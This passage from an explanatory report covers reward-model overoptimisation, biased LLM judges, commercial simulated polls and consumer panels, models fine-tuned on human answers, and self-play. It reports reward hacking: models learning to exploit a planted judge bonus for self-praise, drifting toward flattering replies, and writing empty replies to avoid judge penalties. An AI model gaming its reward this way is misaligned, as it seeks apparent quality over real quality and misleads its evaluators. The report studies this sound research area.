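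*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

### Newer reward models and judges

How much optimisation a reward model can withstand depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for this. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and the quality of outputs is normally distributed, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

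√(min(log M, K))

Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The researchers tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. The best true score rose with the number of comparisons almost exactly as predicted (R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels contained no noise). For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slowdown. Like the 2022 experiments, these tests measure how far one model departs from another and do not include the errors human raters make.

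LLM judges can fail in the same way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge to watch a model learn it. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the reply contained a certain feature. Depending on the run, this feature was a particular word, a blessing, praise of the reply itself, or a particular format.

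In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training. It began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good replies, probably because training on quality made the feature more common before the model had learned to exploit the bonus. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time.

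| Training | Health benchmark | Instruction-following benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge without the planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Judge that rewards a particular word | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Judge that rewards self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Training with the judge that rewarded self-praise left the model worse on both benchmarks than no training at all. Another LLM judge did not always give self-praising models lower scores. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by that second judge, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs got 10.5, while the model trained without the planted bias got 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits the model had learned also earn higher scores from the benchmark's judge.

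A planted bonus is cruder than most natural biases, and the judge that gives the "clean" score is itself flawed. But developers have reported that models learned to write longer, more flattering or more self-congratulatory replies without anyone planting a bias. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* reports that better rubrics increased the reward gained in training by up to 160%, compared with 10 to 20% for earlier rubrics. It also reports that the gains carried over to two other benchmarks, which is stronger evidence because the model was not trained on those scores.

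### Why a random test set overstates reliability

Developers usually test a judge on a random sample of outputs, then use it to select outputs or train models. In the best-of-100 example, the judge with normally distributed errors picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time, and its average error is zero. But its scores for the outputs it selects are about 1.8 points too high on average. A developer who relied on those scores would think selection had improved quality twice as much as it had.

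Good candidates are also harder to tell apart, as similar treatments in a megastudy are. If quality varies half as much among the candidates and the errors stay the same size, the judge picks the better of two outputs 65% of the time instead of 75%. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best outputs determines the result of training, and that average accuracy over all outputs can hide a weakness there. During reinforcement learning, the model may also learn to write kinds of output that weren't in the test set. A simulated judge in a debate would have the same problem with debaters who learn what persuades it.

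Testing the judge on outputs it has already selected gives a more realistic picture. In the example of the flattering phrase, at least one of ten random outputs would contain the phrase only about 10% of the time, and a developer who found it there might dismiss it as a rare glitch. If the judge had picked each of the ten outputs as the best of 100, at least one would almost certainly contain the phrase, and on average six would.

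## Simulated polls and consumers in commercial use

Businesses also buy simulated judgements to choose products and adverts, and some pollsters and political campaigns are trying them out. These customers want to avoid the cost of asking people, so they may never collect the human answers that would reveal a mistake.

### Who sells them

Simile, the company co-founded by researchers from Park's interview study, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). CVS Health, a US healthcare company, used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to study how to persuade patients to take prescribed drugs. Other clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. Its website also lists the telecoms company Telstra and the drinks maker Suntory, which hopes to develop products faster.

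*AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, describes two competitors. Aaru is valued at $1 billion, and its clients include EY and McDonald's. It gives each agent the news that the person being simulated would probably read. Electric Twin uses its customers' data about the people they want to simulate, and averages predictions from several models and prompts. The established research firms Qualtrics and Ipsos are also developing synthetic panels. YouGov (2026) sells Parallax, which checks the results from its AI twins with quick surveys of real consumers.

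Simulated answers have already appeared in the news. In March 2026 Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the finding came from Aaru's AI agents rather than real people. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a survey of 373 real people. If the agents' answers were off by 15 points, the combined result would shift by 3.5 points.

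Silver argues that cheap simulation makes original data more valuable. A model can estimate the views of young Black men who voted for Trump from past patterns, but it will miss a recent shift in those views, so a campaign that surveys these men learns something its rivals don't know. Electric Twin's co-founder, Ben Warner, partly agrees. He sees simulations and polls as different tools and doubts that a simulation would beat asking people how they will vote, but he thinks Electric Twin's simulations could help model turnout. Aaru's founders say their simulations are more accurate than polls, but according to *AI polls are fake polls*, they have not shown this with a prediction made in advance.

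Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and his colleagues wrote rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. He tells Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should not use these groups to learn how voters make sense of politics. It may use them to test a message if the decision is minor and reversible and the simulation is realistic enough, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, warns in the same programme that leaders who consult simulations and repeat the results could pull real opinion towards the artificial version, because politicians shape what the public thinks about. The simulations would then look more accurate than they were when the leaders consulted them.

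### Gallup's trial

Gallup, which has polled Americans for 90 years, is testing Simile's method on its own panel. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 panel members have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Agents are built from these interviews and from survey data, and Gallup compares their answers with the panel's.

Early results for the general population were close enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on questions related to the interviews. Park's and Columbia's results would predict this pattern, but Gallup's announcement gives no figures. Gallup plans to measure how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and how quickly the agents go out of date. Both measurements would be useful to buyers of such a service, because they usually want answers about something new.

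Gallup sees possible uses for simulated responses in testing draft questions, refining hypotheses and modelling hard-to-reach groups. Modelling these groups is the riskiest use, because Gallup has fewer interviews with their members to check the simulation against. Gallup says it will not include simulated responses in its published population estimates or present them as human answers.

### The 2026 midterm elections

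Forecasting an election in advance is a much stronger test of a simulation than matching a past election, because the past result may be in the model's training data. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026), a brochure for twins built from people's observed behaviour, advertises a close match with the 2024 popular vote, which was public long before the brochure appeared. Aaru forecast that election in advance. The day before the vote, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Trump won all four. But the model gave Harris only a 50.5% chance of winning overall, and Nate Silver's poll-based forecast gave her 48.2% on the same day, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two forecasts.

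In a better test, Morris, Leff and Enns of Verasight simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races in the 2026 midterms and fixed their forecasts five weeks before election day. They then compared both the forecasts and polling averages from the same date with preliminary returns from 5 November.

Both forecasts predict the two-party margin, which is the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when other candidates are left out. A result of 52% to 48% is a margin of 4 points. The root-mean-square error summarises the misses over n races:

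RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (predicted margin − actual margin)²)

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Misses of 2, 2 and 11 points average 5 points, but their RMSE is 6.6.

| | Synthetic data | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| RMSE with that lean removed (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

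The third row follows from the first two, because the squared RMSE is the squared lean plus the variance of the errors around it. About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans.

Verasight built its simulation from a table of 21 million combinations of voter traits, which it matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It drew 1,000 personas per state from this table, and GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. A simulation that didn't use real votes and survey data might have done worse.

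The simulation's reliance on 2024 data may also explain the lean, since Trump won that election and the country then moved towards the Democrats. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, because their past behaviour is the least informative. Compared with a survey of actual voters, the simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right (r = 0.79) but made them too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes twins that made such differences too large, so a buyer can't assume that either enlarging or shrinking the simulated differences will correct them.

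With only fourteen races, the simulation's long-run RMSE could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 13 points, and the polls' from about 5 to 10, if the errors in different races were independent. They are not independent, because a national swing that neither method foresaw shifts every race the same way, so the lean is closer to one observation than to fourteen. The two methods differ by only one race in how many winners they picked correctly.

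Verasight sells human surveys, so it had an interest in the result. It also supplied data for The Voter Poll, a survey of voters in the same elections, and its staff built the simulation that lost. But they documented the method publicly and could not adjust the forecasts after seeing the votes. A vendor that believes its system is better could publish forecasts before the next election.

Academics at Amsterdam and Oxford simulated the House elections in the same year. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The model worked through each persona's answer in stages, as psychologists think survey respondents do. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population.

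The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had produced a smaller lead, so the extra detail moved the estimate towards the polls and then 10 points past them. Some of that gap may come from error in the polls. If House polls leaned towards Republicans by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation was about 6 points from the truth. But it would still have leaned towards the Democrats, while Verasight's leaned towards the Republicans. Two careful simulations of the same electorate seem to have erred in opposite directions, so a campaign has no standard correction to apply.

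### Turning written reactions into ratings

Companies more often use simulations to choose between products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Colgate-Palmolive with PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy. The study used 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 Americans each rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same proposed products while playing people with matching demographic traits.

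When the researchers asked for a number, the models typically answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. They then tried a method called semantic similarity rating:

1. The simulated shopper writes a short reaction, such as "I might try it, but it sounds expensive."
2. An embedding model converts the reaction into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The same model converts five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from a very unlikely purchase to a very likely one.
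4. The researchers calculate how similar the reaction is to each statement, subtract the lowest similarity from all five, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.53, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.63. Subtracting 0.50 from each leaves 0, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.13, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives the reaction a 7.5% chance of being a 2, 20% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 32.5% of a 5. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would be almost equally likely.

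This raised the similarity between the distributions of GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

### What the 90% measures

The study's best-known result is that the method achieved 90% of human test-retest reliability. This does not mean that 90% of the answers were right, and nobody took the survey twice. Maier and colleagues randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and calculated each half's average rating. They then measured how well the two sets of averages correlated across the 57 products, and repeated this 2,000 times. The score is

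attainment = correlation between simulation and people / correlation between two halves of the people

GPT-4o scored 90%, and its ordinary correlation with people's average ratings was 0.72. A simulation that scored 100% would be as good a guide as half of a human panel, but higher scores are possible. The published figures imply that the two halves of the panel correlated at about 0.75 to 0.8. A simulation that gave every product's true average would score about 112 to 115%, because its ratings wouldn't have a half-panel's noise.

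This is still a good result because people's average ratings differed very little between products, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, which makes the products' order hard to predict. A statistical model trained on half of the surveys, using shoppers' demographics and basic facts about the products, scored only 65% on the rest. The surveys also came from a company's own research, so the results were probably not in the language models' training data.

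But the researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the 90% may not hold for other surveys. Gemini scored 82% when they wrote new statements for a question about how relevant each product was, but this test used the same products and participants. Maier and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to the many online discussions of such products, and warn that it will not produce valid preferences where the model lacks this knowledge.

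Another of their experiments shows that choosing the prompt that gives the more realistic distribution of ratings can mean choosing the worse one. When they removed all demographic traits from the prompt, the similarity of Gemini's ratings to people's rose to 0.91, but with the best reference statements its attainment fell from 92% to 50%. Gemini now gave nearly every product high ratings, as people do, but was much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

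Maier and colleagues suggest screening ideas with the simulation and testing the most promising ones on people. The human test matters because the idea that scores highest among many in a simulation is likely to be one that the simulation overrated. The same is true of the outputs an LLM judge picks.

### Intending to buy and buying

Even a perfect simulation of these surveys would predict only what people say. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, so participants said they would probably buy most of the products. In a shop, they would have to pay and choose between rival products. Maier and colleagues note that simulated shoppers also do not capture budgets or exposure to marketing.

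The two sources of error compound. Suppose stated intentions correlate at 0.5 with later sales, and a simulation correlates at 0.72 with stated intentions. If the simulation has no other information about sales, its correlation with sales will be 0.72 × 0.5, or 0.36.

Choosing between brands in a survey resembles shopping more than rating a single product does, but it isn't a purchase. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions in which simulated and real consumers made the same brand choice about 79% of the time. The simulated consumers were too positive about brands and differed too little from one another.

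### Repeatable but wrong

A company might trust a simulation because it ran it twice and the results agreed. Steffen Jahn and co-authors tested whether this is a good reason to trust one. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarises the study. They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with new human samples from Prolific and 21 synthetic data sets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covered 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations.

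The simulations' consistency from wave to wave depended on how the respondents were generated. Asking for a whole batch in one prompt gave an average pass rate of 0.59 on the researchers' consistency checks. Building up respondents one after another raised this to 0.75. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it raised it to 0.86, almost the same as the human samples' 0.87. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the methods that raised consistency improved alignment much less.

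A method is repeatable if it gives the same result each time, and valid if the result is true of the people it is meant to describe. If 40% of people would buy a plant-based burger, a simulation that gives 61%, 62% and 61% in three successive weeks is more repeatable than human samples that give 37%, 42% and 40%, but its results are about 21 points too high each time.

The same confusion affects the margin of error. After the 2024 election, an Aaru co-founder said its forecasts had been within their margins of error. The margin would be about 0.15 percentage points for a random sample of 400,000 people, the number of twins that CVS used. But for simulated people, the formula measures only how much the answer would change if the company generated another 400,000 from the same model. It leaves out the model's own error, which could be a hundred times larger.

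Human samples can also give consistent but wrong results. Prolific's participants sign up to take surveys for money, so three samples of them may agree with one another but differ from the public. Some of the mismatch that Jahn and co-authors found could therefore come from the human samples.

Very high repeatability can be a fault in a simulated survey that a company runs every month to track its reputation. If a scandal breaks and the model has no information about it, the simulated ratings will stay level while the real ones fall.

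## Training models on recorded human answers

Most silicon samples and digital twins rely on what a model learned about people from general text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on recorded human answers. In one example, the prompt describes a 42-year-old conservative woman reading a headline about young people's lack of savings, then asks how worried she is about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the number a real participant gave.

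As in pretraining, the model's average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often people give each answer. Training on individual answers should therefore restore some of the variation in answers that assistants lose in post-training.

Researchers can then test a tuned model on new participants in a study it was trained on, a new condition of that study, a new question in that study, or a study outside its training data. In the later tests on this list, the model can copy less from its training data.

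### Gains shrink as the test gets newer

Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The data come from a US programme that runs peer-reviewed experiments on nationally representative samples. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between Llama 3 8B's answers and people's before and after training, on answer scales that run from 0 to 1.

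| New to the model | Before | After | Even split | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| Question | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

Before training, the model did worse than an even split in all three tests, which makes the improvements from training look large. The tuned model's distance was 65% lower than that of an even split for new conditions, 31% lower for new questions and 25% lower for new studies.

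The result for new conditions is better than would be expected from a fresh sample of people, but it may be weak evidence that the model understands treatments, because many treatments barely change people's answers. If 44% of the control group support a policy and a new message raises support to 46%, a model that repeats the control group's answers is off by only 2 points without predicting anything about the message. A comparison with this simple method would show how much the model had learned about the messages.

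The best model at predicting whole new studies was Qwen2.5 14B, which was trained on 170 studies and tested on the other 40. Kolluri and colleagues report that training reduced the distance between its predictions and the human answers by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. Their abstract in the conference proceedings gives a 36% reduction for the same comparison. The tuned model's lead over GPT-4o is similar in the two versions (13% and 15%), so most of the discrepancy probably comes from a different score for the untuned Qwen.

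Prompting the untuned Qwen model to reason before answering achieved much of this gain without any human data. Its distance fell to 0.166, so the tuned model's advantage was only 9%.

Tuning also made predictions of individuals worse. On the lenient accuracy score, which gives credit for near misses, Qwen fell from 72.9 to 69.5, while random guessing scored 61.2. This drop is expected, because the tuned model draws answers from a realistic distribution instead of staying close to the most typical one. Kolluri and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of answers, training it to rank a participant's real answer above one from somebody with a different description. That raised individual accuracy to 74.0 but left the distance at 0.181. A developer therefore has to decide whether the model should predict individuals or groups before choosing how to train it.

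Kim and Lee's models of the General Social Survey showed a similar loss on questions that had never been in the survey. Suh and colleagues used 3,362 survey questions to train models on the share of each group that chose each answer, instead of on individual answers. Their tests included a survey from another institution. Success on another American survey is useful evidence about new wording and new questions, but two pollsters in the same country often ask about the same controversies.

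SocSci210 contains only US participants, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test their models on people from other countries. A model tuned on Americans learns how age, religion and party relate to opinions in the United States. It could become worse at predicting answers in a country where those traits go with different opinions, even if the question is familiar.

### Centaur's tests

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) trained Centaur, the model that did poorly on reworded moral scenarios, on data from psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They kept the parameters of Llama 3.1 70B fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

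Each prompt is a transcript of one person's session, and the model predicts every choice from the text before it. The score, L, is the average negative log-likelihood of the real choices, so exp(−L) is the typical probability the model assigned to them.

| Held-out test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
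| Gambling game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

The new story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets. The gambling game asked people to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and Psych-101 had no version with exactly three options. Psych-101 also contained no studies of logical reasoning, so the last row is the hardest test. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama there, but still gave them low probabilities. The items were based on a US law school admission test whose questions have five options. If these items also had five, assigning equal probability to every option would have given each 20%, slightly more than Centaur gave the answers people chose.

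A new experiment is only partly new to Centaur, because the transcript includes the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. If someone has picked the left-hand slot machine eight times, a model can predict the ninth choice from that pattern, even if it has learned little about slot machines. A pollster with a new question has no earlier answers to it from the same person.

### Does Centaur use the task?

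Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of the model's advantage comes from the sequences of past choices in its prompts. Centaur beat specialised models on some experiments even when the prompt left out the task, and did worse than those models on other experiments when the prompt left out past choices.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts of four experiments in three ways. They removed only the instructions, removed everything except the person's choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four experiments when the instructions were removed and when they were replaced. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and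 does not truly understand instructions.

The false instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion. Centaur was meant to predict a real person, and the rest of the transcript showed that this person did not always press J, so ignoring the instruction was correct. Centaur also did best with the original prompt, so it used some of the information Liu and Ding removed. The choices-only test is stronger evidence, because it shows that in some experiments a person's habits alone can predict their choices better than a psychological theory does.

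Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments, using eight of the models. For a choice with k options, they measured how much of the model's predictive success survived:

R = (ln k − L with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − L with the full prompt)

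R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than giving every option equal probability. Removing the instructions left R at 0.84, so Liu and Ding were right that instructions matter little. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal description of the options, it was −0.26.

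On average, then, the models needed the content of the experiment. Scores below zero mean that they were confidently wrong, perhaps partly because they had never trained on such odd prompts. A model trained from the start on choices alone might do better, so these figures may understate how much can be predicted from the choices. The test also used smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

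Researchers can also check whether Centaur depends on a person's history by making it produce a whole session. Binz and colleagues did this for three kinds of experiment and found behaviour that resembled people's. In one gambling game, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in some runs Centaur failed to change its choices after the rewards switched, and that it did worse than a specialised model on a card-sorting test outside its training data. It kept following old rules more than people did.

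Centaur's creators did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four experiments don't refute the wider research programme but do shift the burden of proof. In later work on post-training, which doesn't name these critics in its main text, Centaur's creators, Binz and colleagues, report that it predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training set, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, with a standard error of 0.10. This is good evidence against simple memorisation. It doesn't settle whether the model follows the task or the person's habits, because the new transcripts also contain the person's earlier choices.

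Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios avoid that problem, since each involves rating a single act. Centaur did no better on them than ordinary Llama. That result covers only 30 items, but it is more relevant to opinion questions than the gambling games are, because opinion questions often have no sequence to learn from.

### Bigger models help on new experiments

Size hardly mattered on familiar experiments for the models Oh and Gobet trained on human choices. With enough added parameters, a tuned model of 0.6 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur, and all 14 tuned models beat the best untuned one, Qwen3 14B.

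Only three of the 14 tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3 14B on 18 experiments that none of them had trained on. The probability that the best tuned model typically gave to people's real choices was 15% higher than the best untuned model's on familiar experiments, but only 8% higher on new ones. Models of different sizes also differed much more on the new experiments. A small tuned model can therefore do as well as a large one in a company's own tests and then fail when the company asks something different.

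### OdysSim

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added human data earlier, during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. They started with a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public data sets, including chats, online discussions, role-play and experiments. They then used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each of 23 tasks and combined the specialists' best outputs into one model, OSim.

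OSim averaged 64.6 over the 23 tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5) and GPT-5.5 (65.2), which were leading models earlier in 2026. Its biggest leads were in conversation and social skills. Five tasks concern judgement and preference:

| Task | Qwen3 8B assistant | OSim without midtraining | OSim | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX | 68.6 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| HumanLLM | 34.1 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 46.9 |
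| SocSci210 | 73.6 | 77.7 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Humanual-Book | 53.6 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 62.4 |
| Humanual-Opinion | 37.2 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| **Average** | **53.4** | **59.1** | **58.4** | |

OSim beat an ordinary assistant of the same size on all five judgement tasks because it was trained on the tasks themselves. Midtraining on 21.4 million interactions doesn't seem to have helped, since the version that skipped it scored slightly higher on average. Midtraining did make the model write more like a person, with shorter replies and fewer stock phrases, which helps it play a customer or a friend.

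Some of these differences may be due to chance, since most tasks had at most 100 test items. On SocSci210, OSim led the ordinary assistant by only 1.5 points. OSim beat the general models only on Humanual-Book, where an LLM judge scores the answers, and its specialist was trained on rewards from the same judge set-up. During earlier training on the Humanual tasks, the model had learned to write empty replies such as "I'm fine" because the judge subtracted points for mistakes and short replies contain few. Zhou and colleagues fixed this by changing the reward, but the win is still more direct evidence that OSim scores well with this judge than that it agrees with people.

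The tests are also less new than the variety of tasks suggests. Zhou and colleagues kept test rows out of the training data and used different personas for testing, so the model couldn't copy a particular answer, but the questions and studies may still have appeared in training. A separate test used an unfamiliar setting, in which OSim played customers of shops and airlines. It reacted to the AI agent almost as real users did, scoring 93.2 compared with 93.5 for people. That is impressive transfer of conversational behaviour, but a customer's reaction to a refund policy is very different from a considered view on a new moral question.

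### Data for judgements nobody has recorded

More answers to the same questions would help little. Kolluri and colleagues found that learning levelled off after training on data from about 10% of the participants. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the data, keeping all 160 experiments in it each time, the largest model's score improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008.

Asking about more subjects would probably be a better use of the same budget. SocSci210 has about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question. With 48 answers each, the same total could cover ten times as many combinations. Forty-eight answers are too few for a good test, because the standard error on an evenly divided yes-or-no question is 7 percentage points. In training, such errors largely average out across questions, so a developer could collect a few answers to each of many training questions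 and many answers to each of a smaller set of test questions.

Nobody has measured in these experiments how much a wider variety of questions would help. Oh and Gobet propose varying the number of experiments instead of the number of participants. A researcher could train models on 20, 40, 80 and 160 experiments and test each model on the same set of new ones. If accuracy kept rising, collecting more kinds of question would be worthwhile. If it levelled off while other methods could still predict people's answers, the training method would need to change.

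The test questions should differ from the training questions in subject as well as wording. To test whether a model can predict views on delivery robots, a researcher would have to remove every question about delivery robots from training, and perhaps those about self-driving cars too. Questions about events after the model's training cut-off are better still, provided people answer them before commentators and pollsters have made the usual positions familiar. Researchers should also record the date of each answer, because people's first reactions to a subject may differ from their views a year later.

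Predicting individuals requires repeated answers from the same people in different settings. Psych-101 and its successor, Psych-201, record each participant in only one experiment, so a model can't learn from these datasets how a person's choices in one task relate to their choices in another. Adding facts such as age, nationality and education to the prompts barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions in Psych-201, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

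Records of people changing their minds are missing for the panels that Leike proposes. These records would need to include each participant's views before and after the discussion, and the arguments and facts they encountered, across many subjects and with the arguments in different orders. A model trained only on final answers could learn where people tended to end up on those subjects, but would have little evidence about how a new argument would change their views on another subject.

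## Self-play as a way to improve the prediction

Collecting human answers on every new subject would be slow and expensive. Self-play might improve a model's predictions with few or no new human answers. Its best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, played millions of games against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time.

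Researchers use "self-play" for two kinds of training. In strict self-play, copies of a model play, argue or talk with each other, and the model learns from the results. In self-training, a looser kind, a model labels questions and then learns from its own labels, with no opponent or partner. Most of the evidence about human judgements comes from self-training.

The hope behind both is that a model has learned more about people than its answers show. GPT-4, for example, predicted the split of opinion much better when it wrote out percentages than when its token probabilities were used as the prediction, although its knowledge was the same both times. If further training could bring out such knowledge on any subject, developers wouldn't have to collect it from people again.

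The obstacle to using self-play is scoring the answers. When a chess program plays itself, the rules determine who won, but a conversation between two copies of a language model doesn't show whether they answered as people would, so somebody has to supply that score. If the score measures something else, such as whether the copies agree, the model will get better at that instead.

### Games with recorded human moves

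Games suit tests of self-play because researchers can compare a program's moves with people's. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points together by making and serving soup. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a simplified version by self-play alone. The agents scored highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people. They had learned to rely on a partner who moved exactly as they would, for instance by always walking the same way round the counter. Agents that had practised with a model trained on recorded human play did better with people.

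Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, has the same problem. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent without any human games. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everyone. Games with partners or several players can have many stable ways to play, and self-play may settle on one that people don't use. Many human judgements are more like Diplomacy than chess. Whether a joke is rude, for example, depends partly on convention, and two copies of a model could settle on a convention of their own.

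One solution is to let the program search for good moves but penalise it for moving away from human play. A network first learns from recorded games how likely people are to choose each move a, which gives h(a). The search then estimates the value of each move, Q(a). The program plays each move with probability

p(a) ∝ h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

This rule maximizes expected value minus λ times the KL divergence from human play. It has the same form as the earlier rule for reward training, with human play in place of the original model. Suppose there are two moves, with values of 0 and 1, and people choose the first 70% of the time and the second 30%.

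| λ | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

With a large λ the program nearly copies people, and with a small one it nearly ignores them.

Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. In chess and Go, search with the penalty predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played better. In Diplomacy, it predicted human moves about as well as imitation and played much better. The gain in accuracy makes sense if people also look ahead, since a network that only imitates sometimes predicts a blunder that a person would have noticed. Bakhtin and colleagues later combined the penalty with self-play training. They entered two agents in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 human players, and both had higher average scores than every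 other participant who played more than two games.

A developer applying the rule to opinions would need a human policy h for the new question, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A rough prediction from similar questions might be enough. The developer would also need a value Q for each answer, and there are no rules to calculate it from. Even with both, the developer would need human answers to choose λ. If people in the example chose the first move 46% of the time, λ = 1 would be right, but the developer couldn't learn that from more games.

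### Language models that set their own questions

Most strict self-play with language models has used tasks with correct answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model acts as both a challenger, which writes requests, and a solver, which responds to them. The training needs no dataset of human requests, but it does need a reward function.

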